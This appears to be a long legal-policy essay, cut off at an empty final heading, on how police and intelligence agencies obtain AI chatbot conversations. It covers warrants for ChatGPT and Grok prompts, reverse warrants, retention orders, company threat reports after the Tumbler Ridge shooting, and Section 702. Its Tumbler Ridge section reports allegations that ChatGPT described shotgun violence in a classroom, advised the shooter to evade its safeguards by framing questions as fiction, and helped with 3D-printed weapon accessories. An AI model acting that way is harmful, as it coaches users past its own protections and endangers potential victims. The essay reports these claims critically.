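Dana's prompts go only to OpenAI's computers, which raises the objection that a communication needs someone to receive it. Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado, both former federal prosecutors, have the most developed answer. Salgado also spent 13 years running Google's responses to law enforcement. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (2026), they argue from the text and history of the 1986 legislation that a prompt counts as contents. Congress defined "electronic communication" broadly and did not require a second person, so a user who uploads a file for personal use is making an electronic communication.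 Congress also knew that people would send data to these services to have it stored or processed, and a prompt is data sent for processing.

In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn supports this with cases about websites. Visiting a website means exchanging information with a computer, usually with no human reading at the other end. She notes that courts have treated these exchanges as electronic communications for more than 20 years. Courts have disagreed more about which parts count as contents, but they have included search queries and information typed into online forms. It would be odd to treat a question typed into Google as contents but not the same question typed into ChatGPT. She thinks the assistant's replies qualify too, since they convey the substance of the exchange.

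This argument is good but leaves some doubt. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision directly addressing whether a one-to-one conversation with a chatbot is a protected electronic communication. The article relies partly on Frank v. Gaos, a class action over Google's disclosure of search queries to other websites, and treats the settlement as recognition that search queries are contents. But companies settle for many reasons, and a settlement does not bind later courts.

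Older chats raise a more technical problem. In Crispin v. Christian Audigier, a federal court in California treated Facebook and MySpace as communication services for unopened messages and as remote computing services for opened ones. ChatGPT's replies appear on the screen as it writes them, so on that approach almost every stored chat would count as opened, and its protection would depend on the rules for remote computing. Those rules protect content only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing to the customer, and the customer has not authorised the company to access it to provide other services. OpenAI trains its models on some chats and checks some for abuse, and a prosecutor could argue that these uses take the chats outside the Act. Dana could reply that training and safety checks are part of running the service she uses. A court would have to decide which argument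 is right.

The government's own paperwork in Maine supports the view that the SCA applies to OpenAI. To show that the court had the power to issue the warrant, the HSI agent cited the Act's definitions and its rules for content in both types of service, without saying which type OpenAI was. Pfefferkorn suggests treating this as a concession that the Act applies, though she admits it may be a weak one. The agent might have copied the paragraph from a template for email warrants, perhaps without consulting anyone in Washington.

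The SCA's text alone does not support Pfefferkorn's further conclusion that the Act requires a warrant for prompts and replies. If OpenAI is a remote computing service, the 1986 rules still allow a subpoena with notice to the user. The warrant requirement comes from the Warshak decision on email and from the companies' refusal to accept less. Pell and Salgado want Congress to close this gap by requiring a warrant whenever the government compels a provider to disclose content. They also want Congress to define "processing services" to suit modern systems and let defendants exclude evidence obtained through certain violations of the Act.

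A ruling that chatbots fall outside the Act would also create difficulties for the government. Pervaiz (2026) explains that the same two definitions shape Section 702 and the CLOUD Act, which governs cross-border demands for data. Officials who want to use those laws against an AI company therefore have a reason to accept that the definitions cover it.

### The FBI's warrant for Grok prompts

In January 2026 the FBI used a warrant to get a man's conversations with Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's xAI. The man was accused of harassing a woman he knew and her husband. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* reports that the FBI alleges he made false emergency calls to send police to the couple's home and threatened mass shootings while posing as the husband. The records included prompts used to make about 200 pornographic videos of a woman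 who closely resembled the wife. He also allegedly used Grok to write a complaint about the husband and sent it to the husband's employer.

In this case, the FBI had already identified its suspect before it asked for his prompts. According to Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement*, agents searched the suspect's home under a warrant and seized his devices, and he admitted in an interview that he used AI. The browser history on his Chromebook pointed to Grok. The FBI then asked for his prompts, which it could do by naming his account. Pfefferkorn says the warrant for the prompts went to xAI, while Court Watch says it went to X, the social network in the same corporate group. That warrant remains sealed, so it is not known whether the FBI relied on the SCA.

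OpenAI says it requires a warrant for content, except in emergencies. In the policy that Pfefferkorn quotes, xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", without specifying which document is needed for which type of data. Read literally, this would allow xAI to hand over conversations in response to a subpoena, but it may mean only that xAI will ask for whatever the law requires in each case.

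The FBI got a warrant anyway. Pfefferkorn takes this, together with the Maine case, as a sign that federal policy is to get one. The FBI may also have simply been cautious. Defendants can challenge evidence obtained with a subpoena, and prosecutors could lose that evidence if courts decide that the Fourth Amendment protects chats. A warrant avoids most of that risk, and the good-faith exception may save the evidence even if the warrant is defective. But two warrants do not commit the government to getting one in future cases. An agency that wants information for something other than a trial has less reason to worry about whether a judge will admit it.

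### From one user to many

To comply with the warrant in Maine, OpenAI had to find an account from the words exchanged in it. The same kind of search could return a list of accounts. Pfefferkorn compares this to a warrant for everyone who searched Google for a particular street address. That list might include an arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

Suppose the agents investigating Dana's employer did not know about her. They could ask OpenAI for the account of every user in Ohio who had asked, during one month, whether a person can go to prison for entering false invoices. They might get Dana, along with an accounting student, a shop owner cheated by a supplier, and a novelist working on a plot. Each would depend on the agents to read the rest of the conversation sensibly.

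Prompt searches could also be broader than keyword searches. A keyword search for an address finds people who typed that address, but a chatbot company could use its own models to find conversations about a subject, such as invoice fraud, however users had phrased them. Someone would have to decide which conversations counted as being about that subject, and that decision would determine how many people the police learned about. OpenAI has not published what its systems can do in such searches, so it is unclear how far back it can search or how much work a search takes.

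OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the account unambiguously, which gives the company a ground for refusing requests that don't. The Maine warrant arguably met this requirement, because the long replies could hardly match more than one account. Pfefferkorn thinks a request for a list of everyone who entered some prompt would violate the policy. But the policy is not law, and a company that refuses a signed warrant still has to persuade a judge to cancel or narrow it.

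She also asks what OpenAI would do if the prompts concerned protests, abortion or immigration status, and whether chief executive Sam Altman's closeness to the Trump administration affects how the company answers federal demands. There is no public evidence that it has. The question would matter most for reverse warrants, because the people on the list would usually not learn of the warrant in time to object, so only the company could.

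Google's experience suggests that demands grow once a company starts to comply. Geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States. According to Pfefferkorn, Google pushes back on at least some warrants for search terms.

### The dispute over reverse warrants

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, argues in Pfefferkorn's summary that the SCA probably does not authorise reverse searches and that they likely violate the Fourth Amendment. He expects investigators to extend them to chatbots, because chat histories are a "gold mine of evidence". The Act's wording gives his first objection some support, since it lets the government demand records about "a subscriber to or customer of" a service, which suggests a particular person. This is not conclusive, because the singular in federal statutes ordinarily includes the plural.

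The constitutional objection to reverse warrants is that police use them to look for suspects in a crime, whereas they seek an ordinary warrant when they already have grounds to suspect someone. If 40 people match a prompt, the police may have good reason to think one of them is guilty but no particular reason to suspect the other 39. Defenders answer that the Fourth Amendment requires probable cause to believe that a search will turn up evidence, and that a narrow enough search can meet this test before police know who the culprit is.

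Courts have divided along similar lines over geofence warrants. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court held that such a warrant was a "general warrant", which leaves officers free to rummage and which the Fourth Amendment was written to prohibit. That same year, the Fourth Circuit panel in Okello Chatrie's case found that there had been no search. The Supreme Court has now rejected the panel's view without endorsing the Fifth Circuit's.

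Orin Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, told the Supreme Court that geofence warrants are not inherently general warrants and that the Fourth Amendment permits them if they are narrow enough in time and space. He thought the first step of the warrant in *Chatrie* met that standard, but called the second step, the follow-up on selected users, unclear.

The U.S. Supreme Court left all of this to the Fourth Circuit, which must decide whether each of the three steps had probable cause and described precisely enough what the police could obtain. In October 2026 the Fourth Circuit scheduled a new argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged it to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To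 Limit Digital Warrants*. Reason's *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie* (2026) covered the dispute over the warrant on 2 December.

If the Fourth Circuit approves the three steps, prosecutors could adapt them for prompts. OpenAI would first produce anonymised conversations matching a description, then more conversations from the accounts that interested the police, and finally the users' names. The first step would protect people less than it did with location data, because coordinates take some work to link to a person, whereas people often mention their employer, their town or their children's names in a chat. A search of prompts also has no obvious equivalent of a 150-metre circle. A judge can see on a map how many houses a geofence covers, but cannot easily tell how many people asked ChatGPT about invoices last month.

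If the court rejects the warrant in Chatrie, the Maine warrant would probably still stand, because it targeted one person whom the agents already had reason to suspect. It would be harder to defend under Justice Gorsuch's opinion in that case, which no other justice joined. In his view, making a company go through its users' data is already a search. If OpenAI had to look through everyone's chats to find one about Sherlock Holmes, then on that view the government searched a very large number of people to find one person.

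### When deleted chats stayed on the server

The Maine agents got their warrant about five months after the Sherlock Holmes conversation, and they could obtain the chat only if OpenAI still had it. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it, but for part of 2025 it could not do so.

The reason was a set of copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by the New York Times and others, who claimed that ChatGPT reproduced their work and wanted its past answers as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT's output logs and to store them separately until she said otherwise, according to Colorado Lawyer. The order included temporary chats and the answers OpenAI sent to paying business customers through its programming interface, as Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including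 deleted chats*. OpenAI objected that it would have to keep billions of conversations that users expected to disappear, but the district judge upheld the order. The duty ended in September 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court*.

This could matter in a criminal case. If the suspect in Maine had deleted the Sherlock Holmes chat on the day it took place, 18 April, OpenAI might still have had it when Wang issued her order 25 days later and, if so, would have had to keep it through the summer. Wang was thinking about copyright, but police with a warrant can generally get what a provider has, whatever its reason for keeping it.

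The same suits led to a second dispute, over chats that users had not deleted. The publishers first asked for 1.4 billion logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* recounts that OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million and later tried to restrict it to conversations that matched search terms about the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, which excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and chats by ChatGPT Enterprise customers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that she found OpenAI had failed to explain how producing the logs put users' privacy at risk when an existing order already restricted how the plaintiffs could use evidence.

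OpenAI strongly opposed handing over the logs. In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, it told Wang that courts do not let people who sue Google dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. In a later filing, OpenAI (2025) said all parties agreed that the sample contained a great deal of private, confidential and privileged material from people not involved in the case. It cited an article by Ohm on how often anonymisation fails. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* lists the safeguards he found sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details and the restrictions on the plaintiffs' use of the logs.

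The order is hard to reconcile with the theory that the SCA protects chats. Colorado Lawyer explains that the Act has no exception for civil discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence, and that courts have therefore refused to let litigants subpoena email and social media companies for users' messages. If chat logs have the same protection as email, OpenAI would need some other exception to give the publishers 20 million logs. OpenAI was a party to the suit and the logs had no names on them, but neither fact clearly exempts the disclosure from the Act's ban on divulging contents "to any person or entity".

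Once the plaintiffs have the logs, the SCA offers little protection, because it restricts service providers, not a newspaper's lawyers. The sample would be a poor source for investigators seeking a particular person's chats, since it is a small fraction of the total and has no names attached. The people in it rely on the court's confidentiality order and OpenAI's editing for protection, and Anderson Kill considers it unclear how thorough that editing is.

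### What a warrant reaches when the provider cannot read the chats

Google stopped having to answer geofence warrants by moving location histories onto users' phones. An AI company could do something similar by not keeping chats or by storing them in a form it cannot read.

With zero retention, the provider deletes each prompt and reply as soon as it has answered. A warrant would then produce account records, such as the user's name, payment details and login times, but no past conversations. Companies that sell virtual private networks, which hide a customer's internet traffic, already work much this way. Tom's Guide describes a Greek case from April 2025 in which the head of one such company, Windscribe, appeared in court over a user's alleged crime. The company had no data on the user to hand over, and the court dismissed the case.

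Investigators could still try to capture later conversations as the user typed them. Pfefferkorn explains that intercepting communications in transit requires a wiretap order from a federal district judge, which is harder to get than a warrant for stored data. A preservation request would not cover later conversations, since it applies only to records that already exist. But Wang's order shows that a court can make a company start keeping what it used to delete, at least in a civil case. Users who had relied on the deletion policy could do nothing about the conversations they had already had.

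With user-held encryption keys, the provider stores the chat history but only the user can unlock it, so a warrant produces scrambled text along with the account records. This works well for messages between two people, because the company carrying them never needs to read them. A chatbot, however, has to read the prompt to answer it. Encryption can protect Dana's saved conversation from a later warrant, but her words must still be readable while the model is working on them. If that happens on the provider's computers, she depends on the company not keeping a copy.

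AI companies also have stronger reasons to keep readable data than Google had with location histories. They use chats to train their models and to look for abuse, and an assistant is more useful if it remembers earlier conversations. Pfefferkorn points out that the more a model can remember, the more complete a record the company holds of the user's life. The law described so far mostly lets the company decide whether to keep readable data. A government that owned part of a provider, or could threaten its business, could weaken users' protection without requesting anyone's chats, by pressing the company to keep them longer. It could then obtain them with an ordinary warrant.

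If the model runs on the user's own device, the provider has no conversation to hand over, though Tom's Guide warns that such assistants may be less capable than the big-name ones. If the device saves the chat, police can still look for it there, as the FBI looked through the Chromebook before it asked for the Grok prompts.

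## Conversations that companies report to the police on their own

The agents in Maine already knew about the conversation they had to request from OpenAI. In Jesse Van Rootselaar's case, OpenAI's reviewers had examined her account, but nobody had told the police that it existed.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the town's secondary school, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. She then apparently shot herself.

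OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation but not the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral.

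The Tumbler Ridge shooter's flagged ChatGPT conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, an internet-law clinic at the University of Ottawa. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026), McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes told ministers that the system had flagged her several times in one month and that employees had debated going to the police. A police spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack. Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and gave that to the police too.

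Little of what she wrote is public. The magazine Mother Jones alleged in September that ChatGPT had vividly described what a shotgun could do in a classroom and had advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) pointed out that the magazine's article does not describe its sources. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a second article, which alleged that ChatGPT had helped her with 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack. If that is right, some of the worst material may date from after the ban. OpenAI's mistake would then have been partly failing to notice that she had come back, as well as misjudging when to call the police.

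O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will refer the case, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised the Canadian police a direct contact and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI had brought in outside experts to revise the criteria "several months" before the letter, so probably before the attack, but it evidently had not rechecked this account against the new criteria.

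Canadian ministers wanted more. They had met OpenAI two days before the letter and left disappointed, and the justice minister threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. On 5 March, Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026) reported that Solomon had asked Sam Altman to re-examine every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year and reconsider sending it to the RCMP. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Owen's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner separately ordered the company to produce documents about the shooting, and OpenAI is challenging that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

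### What the Stored Communications Act lets a provider volunteer

OpenAI serves most of its users outside Europe through an American company that operates under US law. So if the Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers chatbots, it presumably protected Van Rootselaar's chats much as it protects those of Dana, the bookkeeper in Ohio. Section 2702 of the Act bans divulging content, with exceptions that allow disclosure but don't require it, so the Act did not require OpenAI to call anyone.

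The emergency exception depends on the provider's good-faith belief that a danger of death or serious injury is too urgent to wait. OpenAI's 2025 test, which required imminent planning, was stricter than the statute, but reviewers who had just found no credible plan could hardly have claimed to believe there was an emergency. The looser criteria can cover a user who has named no target, weapon or date. Such a user may well be dangerous, but it is harder to argue that the danger is too urgent to wait for a warrant.

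The exception also leaves out foreign police such as the RCMP, because it covers disclosure only to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as an American one. Read literally, it means OpenAI could send a Canadian's threats to the FBI, which could pass them on, but could not send them directly to the RCMP. Yet the same definition lets OpenAI give the RCMP the user's name and address, because a provider may disclose non-content data to anyone who is not a governmental entity.

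A provider may also disclose content with the user's consent. OpenAI could argue that Dana consented when she signed up, because it reserves the right in its privacy policy to report users who break its terms. In a 2013 case about Gmail, a federal judge in California did not accept a similar argument and let users sue under the related wiretap law, because Google had not told them clearly enough in its terms what it did with their email. OpenAI's clause is more explicit about the police. But if a sentence in the terms of service counted as consent, any company could exempt itself from the ban, and Congress would have had little reason to add separate exceptions for emergencies and child abuse.

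Another exception lets a provider disclose what is necessary to protect its own "rights or property". This fits cases where a user pays with stolen cards or tries to break into OpenAI's servers. It fits a threat against a school poorly, although lawsuits may tempt companies to interpret it broadly. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging among other things that a gunman had sought ChatGPT's advice before killing two people at Florida State University. A company facing such claims could argue that reporting users protects it from liability, but that reasoning would let it report almost anyone.

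### Child-abuse reports

Federal law requires a provider that learns of an apparent offence involving child sexual abuse material to notify the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearing house that forwards reports to the police. The SCA has an exception that permits these reports. Since 2024, a large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for the first failure and up to $1 million for later ones.

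OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, and Anthropic made 15,079. The gap is weak evidence about the two companies' users, since the services differ in size and in what people can do with them. OpenAI's reports far outnumber the government demands for user data that it counted in the same six months, so most cases in which it passes on information about its users start with its own detection systems, not with an investigator's request.

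Hash matching produced 12,614 of Anthropic's reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and a provider can compare it with the codes of known abuse images without anyone looking at the picture. A machine-learning classifier, which estimates whether a new image is abusive, produced 2,018 reports. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking, imminent risk to a minor and similar matters. OpenAI also uses hashes and classifiers, along with blocklists and reasoning models, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* page.

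Hashes work for illegal images because the same images keep circulating. There is no comparable list of threats to match against, because two people planning a shooting will describe it differently, and a novelist may describe one in more detail than either. To find threats, a company has to rely on software that interprets what people mean and on employees who check the results.

### What the police may open without a warrant

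The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a private company's search, even if the company gives the results to the police. Under the private-search rule established in United States v. Jacobsen (1984), officers can repeat what a private party has done, but they generally need a warrant to go significantly further. In that case, Federal Express employees opened a damaged package, found plastic bags of white powder hidden in a tube, and called federal agents. An agent took the bags out again and tested the powder, which was cocaine. The Supreme Court held that he had not needed a warrant, because he learned nothing by looking that the employees had not already learned, and the test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

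In United States v. Ackerman (2016), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit applied the rule to email. AOL's filter had matched the hash of one of four images attached to a message. AOL sent the whole message to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the court, held that NCMEC counted as part of the government because Congress had given it duties and powers that private organisations lack, including permission to receive and review material that would be illegal for others to possess. He added that even if NCMEC were private, it had acted as the government's agent. He held that the analyst had conducted a search, because opening the message and the other attachments went further than AOL had. Ackerman eventually lost because the courts applied the good-faith exception.

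In United States v. Wilson (2021), Google's system had matched four attachments to known images, and Google had reported them without an employee looking at them. A police officer then opened the files without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that this was an unlawful search, because the officer saw what the pictures showed, while Google had known only that their hashes matched. The Second Circuit took the same view in 2024. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had ruled the opposite, reasoning that a hash match leaves almost no doubt about what a file contains.

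Whether the police need a warrant to read a chat log would depend largely on whether anyone at the company had read it. Suppose Dana writes that she is taking a gun to the office, and an OpenAI reviewer reads the conversation and sends it to the police. The police can read that conversation without a warrant, but they would need one to read her others. If OpenAI attached her whole chat history to a report about a single conversation, the police would be in much the same position as the analyst who opened AOL's email.

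If OpenAI instead forwarded the chat unread after a classifier flagged it, the police would probably need a warrant to read it, even in Ohio, where the Sixth Circuit lets them open hash-matched images without one. A classifier only estimates what Dana meant, which is much less certain than a match with a known file. Human review is the best safeguard against reporting a novelist, but it also lets the police read the same words without a warrant.

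### When the company's scan becomes the government's

All of this assumes that the company searched as a private party. Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989) shows how that assumption can fail. Federal rules required railroads to take blood and urine from crews after serious accidents, but only allowed them to run breath and urine tests after certain lesser incidents and rule violations. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment covered the optional tests too. It wrote that the government had done "more than adopt a passive position", since it had overridden conflicting state laws and union agreements, forbidden the railroads to bargain away their power to test, and claimed a right to see the results.

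Lower courts have mostly refused to extend this reasoning to companies that scan for child abuse material. Under the express terms of the reporting statute, providers do not have to monitor users or search for this material, and they have commercial reasons to keep it off their services. In United States v. Rosenow (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that Yahoo and Facebook had searched a user's accounts as private parties, even though the law required them to report what they found.

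A lab that scans chats for its own reasons therefore needs no warrant. If a statute or an agency requires the scanning, it may be a government search of all the lab's users. No judge could issue an ordinary warrant for that, because there is no probable cause to suspect most of them, so the government would need another justification. The Court accepted one in Skinner because the tests were meant to prevent train crashes rather than catch criminals. In Ferguson v. City of Charleston (2001), a public hospital had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and given positive results to the police. The Court rejected the government's justification because the immediate purpose was to gather evidence for law enforcement. A law requiring AI companies to search for threats and report them to the police would look more like the hospital's programme, though its defenders would say that its main aim was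 to stop attacks and that prosecution was secondary.

A legislature that wants more reports thus has a reason not to order the searches. It can penalise companies for failing to report what they find and let them decide whether to search. This distinction is hard to apply to government pressure that isn't legally binding. If an American official had made Solomon's request, the official would have chosen which records to search and why. OpenAI could still say that it had its own reasons to comply, such as preventing deaths and avoiding lawsuits, and a defendant would have to show that the government's involvement mattered more. If the government also owned shares in OpenAI, it could make the same request privately as an investor, and the defendant might never hear of it.

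### Bills that approach a duty to report threats

Canada's government introduced its online-safety bill on 10 June 2026. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to publish guidelines on when a service "should notify" the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is well below OpenAI's old one, which required credible and imminent planning. But the provision does not directly require services to follow the guidelines, and chatbot companies would have to disclose their criteria for contacting the police only if they have any. The bill also states that it does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content.

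By contrast, under another clause, if a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously harm someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a group campaigning against the bill, argues in the Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions* that companies could comply only by monitoring everything. He also expects fines of up to 3% of global revenue to push them into reporting innocent people.

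Neilson's first point is right in a limited sense, since software would have to check every message. But a chatbot already processes every message to answer it, and it could display a helpline without storing the chat or showing it to an employee. Neilson also suggests that the crisis service might turn out to be the RCMP, but the clause directs the user to the service and doesn't require the company to send the conversation there. His argument about fines is stronger. The bill does little to penalize a company for reporting too many people, but one that misses a killer can expect an investigation of everything it did.

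The bill may change before it becomes law. In late July it was waiting for debate at second reading, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-34* (2026). On 19 October the justice minister tabled the required statement on its constitutional effects, the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. British Columbia's attorney general had already complained that the bill fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

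California has focused on suicide. A 2025 law, SB 243, requires chatbot platforms to have procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal users (California State Assembly, 2026). Under a further bill, if a user made a "credible crisis expression", the chatbot could not reply until a human moderator had reviewed it and decided what to do under the company's own policy, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The state would receive information each year about how companies did this. If a moderator passed a conversation to the police, a defendant could cite Skinner to argue that the company had read it only because California required someone to.

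### Should companies report more?

The best argument for a lower threshold is that OpenAI was trying to judge something it could not investigate. Its reviewers could see that a user was writing about gun violence, but unlike the police, they could not ask whether there was a gun in the house or whether a teacher was already worried. Banning the account without telling anyone may have made matters worse, because Van Rootselaar carried on under a second account that OpenAI did not connect to her. British Columbia's claim that one call could have prevented the attack remains an allegation, and it depends on what the police could have done with a report about violent scenarios eight months earlier.

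Dangerous users are hard to identify because very few people who write about violence are going to commit it. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant and 100 of them are planning an attack. A system that catches 99 of the 100, and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand, will flag about 100,000 innocent people. If human reviewers clear 99% of those, the police will still receive reports on about 1,000 innocent people and at most 99 dangerous ones. These numbers are invented, and reviewers might do better or worse, but any search for something this rare has the same problem. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* acknowledges that automated systems may miss a user's intent.

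There seem to be no published error rates for threat reports, but Anthropic's figures on banned accounts give a rough idea of how often moderation goes wrong. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about a tenth of those appealed. The comparison is imperfect because most of these bans probably had nothing to do with violence, and people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Banned users can at least appeal, but someone a company reports to the police may not know about it, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises to notify users cover government requests for data, not tips the companies send themselves.

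Reporting can also drive away the people it is meant to help. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many users reacted angrily when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might refer imminent threats to the police. Anger online is weak evidence that people changed what they typed. But someone frightened by their own violent thoughts has an obvious reason to hide them from a chatbot that might call the police, and may then miss a suggestion to get help.

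The law has faced a similar problem with therapists. Since Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), therapists in California have had to take reasonable steps to protect a foreseeable victim when a patient poses a serious danger to that person. OpenAI's new criteria go further by allowing a report when the user has named no target, and its reviewers have never met the user. Such reports are defensible if reviewers reserve them for conversations that suggest real preparation, such as acquiring a weapon or rehearsing an attack, but much less so if a violent story is enough to prompt one.

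Nobody outside the companies can check which of these is happening. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the number of child-abuse reports they send, and OpenAI also publishes the number of emergency requests from the police, but neither company's transparency page gives the number of people the company reported for threats on its own initiative. Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to publish that number and name each police force they notified. They would give the circumstances of each report only to the regulator.

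## Section 702 surveillance and its lapse in June 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies order US companies to hand over the messages of people the agencies choose. A company that receives an order must comply and keep it secret, whereas OpenAI decided for itself whether to tell the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar. The agencies may choose only foreigners outside the United States, but need not suspect them of anything.

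Surveillance under Section 702 has continued since the law lapsed in June 2026, and most of the debate in Washington is about the Americans whose messages the agencies collect incidentally.

### From the yearly certification to a search for a name

Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence draw up a certification with rules for choosing targets, limiting the use of Americans' information, and searching what the agencies collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court checks the rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and either approves them for up to a year or orders changes. The court does not approve individual targets. Its *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) shows the usual timing, with the Justice Department filing its papers on 17 January and the court ruling on 18 March.

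The government can then send US companies directives ordering them to help. A company that defies a valid directive faces fines of $250,000 a day or more, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). Companies have immunity from lawsuits over their compliance with a directive.

Analysts at the agencies choose the targets and identify them to companies by email address or phone number. They must reasonably believe that each target is a foreigner abroad, and a "significant purpose" of the surveillance must be to obtain foreign intelligence, a broad term that includes information about the conduct of US foreign affairs. In an explainer reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), Hannah James and Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank that wants Section 702 reformed, give the example of a London journalist with sources in the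 British government. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The company hands over the target's communications, including any with Americans. The agencies may not target a foreigner in order to surveil a particular American. But they can keep, within limits, the American messages they collect incidentally, and search them later. The FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Counterterrorism Center run warrantless searches using Americans' names, phone numbers or email addresses. Since 2024, the law has forbidden the FBI, with a few exceptions, to run such a search solely to find evidence of a crime.

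### Could the agencies send a directive to an AI lab?

They can send a directive only to an "electronic communication service provider". The U.S. Code's definition of that term includes telephone companies, "a provider of electronic communication service" and "a provider of a remote computing service". The last two are the same categories that the Stored Communications Act (SCA) uses, and ChatGPT appears to fit at least one of them. If it does, the argument that protects Dana from having her chats handed to the police also exposes foreign users' chats to directives.

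A lab outside both categories could still fall under two broader ones. The first covers any other "communication service provider" with access to communications as they are transmitted or stored. A lab could object that it sells answers, not communication. Congress made that objection much weaker in 2024 by adding the second category, which covers "any other service provider" with access to "equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. PolicyRisk's *§1881 Definitions*, a summary of the statute, notes that there are exclusions, but these are for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants and would not help OpenAI.

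Congress made the change after the surveillance court ruled that the old definition did not cover an unnamed company, which press reports said ran data centres. The Justice Department promised to use the new clause only for that type of company, but a later administration could drop the promise. Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, wants the clause narrowed. His office warns in *Lee, Durbin Introduce Bipartisan Protections Against Warrantless Data Searches* (2026) that the clause would reach almost any business or religious organisation that uses email. The older definition was already wide. Before the change, the privacy lawyer Peter Swire wrote in a chapter published by the law firm Alston & Bird that he thought a European ruling against Section 702 would affect almost any company operating in both the EU and the US.

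So an AI lab is very probably a provider. No known public document shows whether the agencies have used Section 702 on one. Directives are secret, company names are redacted from published court opinions, and companies may report secret orders only in wide numerical bands. There may also be legal interpretations the public has never seen. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes a member of Congress who had read a letter by Senator Ron Wyden about "a secret government interpretation of FISA law". Nothing public indicates whether that interpretation concerns the definition of a provider.

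### An American's emails in a foreigner's chat

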